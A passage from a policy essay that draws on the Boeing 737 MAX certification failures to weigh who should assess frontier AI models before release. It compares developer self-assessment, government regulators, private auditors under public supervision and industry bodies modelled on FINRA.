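Moving the decision outside Norcroft would not be enough on its own, because an outside assessor who saw the March design would probably have reached the same conclusion as Norcroft's team. In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a national standards body to which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Norcroft made its change 21 days before release, so the body could have spent a month testing an outdated version. FAA engineers had the same problem with MCAS, and the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines aircraft even though it had an FAA certificate.

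*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit state the assumptions it depends on, and that its findings lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. A finding that depended on human approval would have expired the day Norcroft removed that approval.

The choice of assessor matters more after someone has found the problem. Norcroft's managers would then have to choose between delaying the release and persuading themselves that one in 10,000 was acceptable after all. An outside assessor with the power to refuse the release would have less incentive to accept that figure.

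### A regulator that does not exist

A government can delegate a decision only if it has the power to make it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. No American public body can refuse to approve an AI model, so a developer's self-assessment is not delegated.

The Special Committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which were among the more favourable reviews of the 737 MAX, both accepted delegation on the condition that the FAA oversaw it properly. The United States has no AI regulator that could meet that condition, so the lessons of these reviews for AI self-assessment are limited. People who blame Boeing alone believe that the existing rules and supervision would have worked with an honest company, but it does not follow that an honest company can do without them.

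Barkett and colleagues call AI developers' safety policies and evaluations the same "self-certification dynamic" that contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. If anything, AI developers face fewer outside checks than Boeing did. Boeing had to meet rules it had not written, and the FAA issued the type certificate. AI developers define their own danger thresholds, test their models against them and decide what to do about the results.

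State laws do little to change this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois alongside California and New York as states with laws on advanced AI, and describes their laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU comes closer to meeting the condition, since the European Commission can have a model withdrawn.

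#### Does AI need an aviation-style regulator?

Aircraft need a government certificate before they fly, but most products do not need one before they go on sale. Brundage and colleagues describe the EU's system for goods such as electronics, in which manufacturers may declare their own products safe. They must still test the products against common standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility. Regulators spot-check products and can order recalls, and an accredited outside body must review the design of high-risk products. So the case for an AI regulator with standards and the power to stop a product does not depend on requiring approval for every model before release. The regulator could require it only for the most dangerous models.

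The lack of accepted standards is a more serious obstacle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI with aviation software, where the DO-178 standard requires developers to trace each stage of their work. AI has no comparable risk thresholds that anyone can verify. Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations, two of them former US government AI officials, say there is no settled science of assessing advanced models. Without a standard, a regulator that refused to approve a model would be hard to distinguish from one acting arbitrarily.

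But aviation's numbers were less reliable than this contrast implies. Boeing met the one-in-10-million limit for one MCAS failure partly by misusing FAA guidance. DO-178 could not have corrected that, because its requirements come from the safety analysis of the whole system. MCAS did what its designers had specified. A regulator can also be useful before it has numerical thresholds. The FAA issues special conditions for novel features, and an AI regulator could start by making developers justify the assumptions their safety arguments depend on.

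Sunstein (2026) argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission* that the United States needs such an agency now, ideally with five members and some independence from the president. But Sunstein doubts that Congress has the constitutional authority to make it independent. A lack of independence would matter in practice, since the FAA's managers gave way to Boeing even though the agency had ample legal power.

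### Who should assess instead

Writers who apply aviation's experience to AI mostly oppose leaving assessment to the developers, but they disagree about who should take over.

*Certified Safe* (2024) would give the decision to the government. Its scheme, based mainly on the FAA's type certification, would require a developer to get the regulator's permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power. Only the most expensive models would need permission, so there would be few cases. This has an advantage over aircraft certification, because the regulator becomes involved before the company has spent most of its money. But the proposal justifies its choice of template partly by the "stellar safety records" of the FAA and the US drug regulator. Like the Special Committee's statistics, a good overall record doesn't show that the FAA is good at judging new technology.

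Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do much of the rest. They base this on a comparison of nine American and European oversight regimes, in which public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe, the risk uncertain and the information sensitive. The study did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. It also describes public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aircraft certification, including judging the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the final approval of MCAS.

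Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They conclude from the 737 MAX that delegating certification to the company being certified creates dangerous conflicts of interest, and that auditors who lack expertise can become "rubber stamps". Their safeguards include standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits.

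"Frontier AI Auditing", a paper from January 2026, defines four levels of assurance and judges the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An outside auditor would therefore still depend partly on the developer's honesty, as the FAA did on Boeing's.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a hypothetical in which Boeing had spun out its safety work into a separate company, licensed and supervised by the FAA. Boeing managers could not have ordered that company's engineers to approve an aircraft quickly. But Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the new company would have depended on one customer for most of its income. The paper partly anticipates such problems. It calls for several competing regulators and treats the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing as a warning about its own proposal.

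There are also few leading AI developers, so their auditors could end up in the same position. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has its own standards and a long history of testing how products fail.

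#### The case for industry control

Those who want industry to lead tend to look to finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokers with industry funding, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis's proposal follows this arrangement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the appeal because technical experts could update their tests nearly as fast as AI models change, while the government kept the final say.

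Cato nevertheless opposes copying FINRA. When Congress set up the system in the 1930s, the government was supposed to keep its power in reserve. The exchanges fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the commission much more control. Cato expects the same to happen with AI, and proposes several private evaluation bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field, such as cybersecurity or biology. The government would either make or promptly review any decision to block a release or punish a company.

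Even this proposal, from an organisation that distrusts regulation, does not leave the decision to the developer. It is closer to what the FAA was supposed to do than to what AI companies do now.

### The expertise argument

The argument for letting developers assess themselves is much the same as the Special Committee's argument for delegation. The people who understand advanced models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Barkett and colleagues, who oppose self-assessment, agree that the necessary expertise comes from building the models, and think the gap between developers and outsiders grows every year. Lorica and the Council on Foreign Relations piece also describe talent as a serious constraint. According to Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, the FAA had the same difficulty because companies like Boeing paid engineers more.

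This is a good reason to use developers' knowledge, but a weaker reason to let them make the decision. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers can explain their design to whoever makes the finding, and AI developers could do the same for an outside assessor. Developers may also know about a danger and fail to act on it, as Boeing's unit did with the 10-second simulator result.

The builders don't have all the relevant expertise either. The FAA and NASA had better evidence than Boeing about pilots' reaction times, and people who study attackers, diseases or human error may likewise see risks in an AI model that its designers overlook. Barkett and colleagues go too far when they write that expertise accumulates at the developers "and nowhere else". Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers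 then fixed them. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report also found weak reasoning.

These assessors succeeded with the developers' cooperation, so their record does not show that outsiders could take over the whole task. It does suggest that a fairly small team can check an argument it could not have produced alone. But checking also takes practice, and Stein and colleagues recommend that public institutes carry out some audits themselves, partly to build competence. The FAA's experience supports this, since its engineers lost familiarity with designs they no longer worked on.
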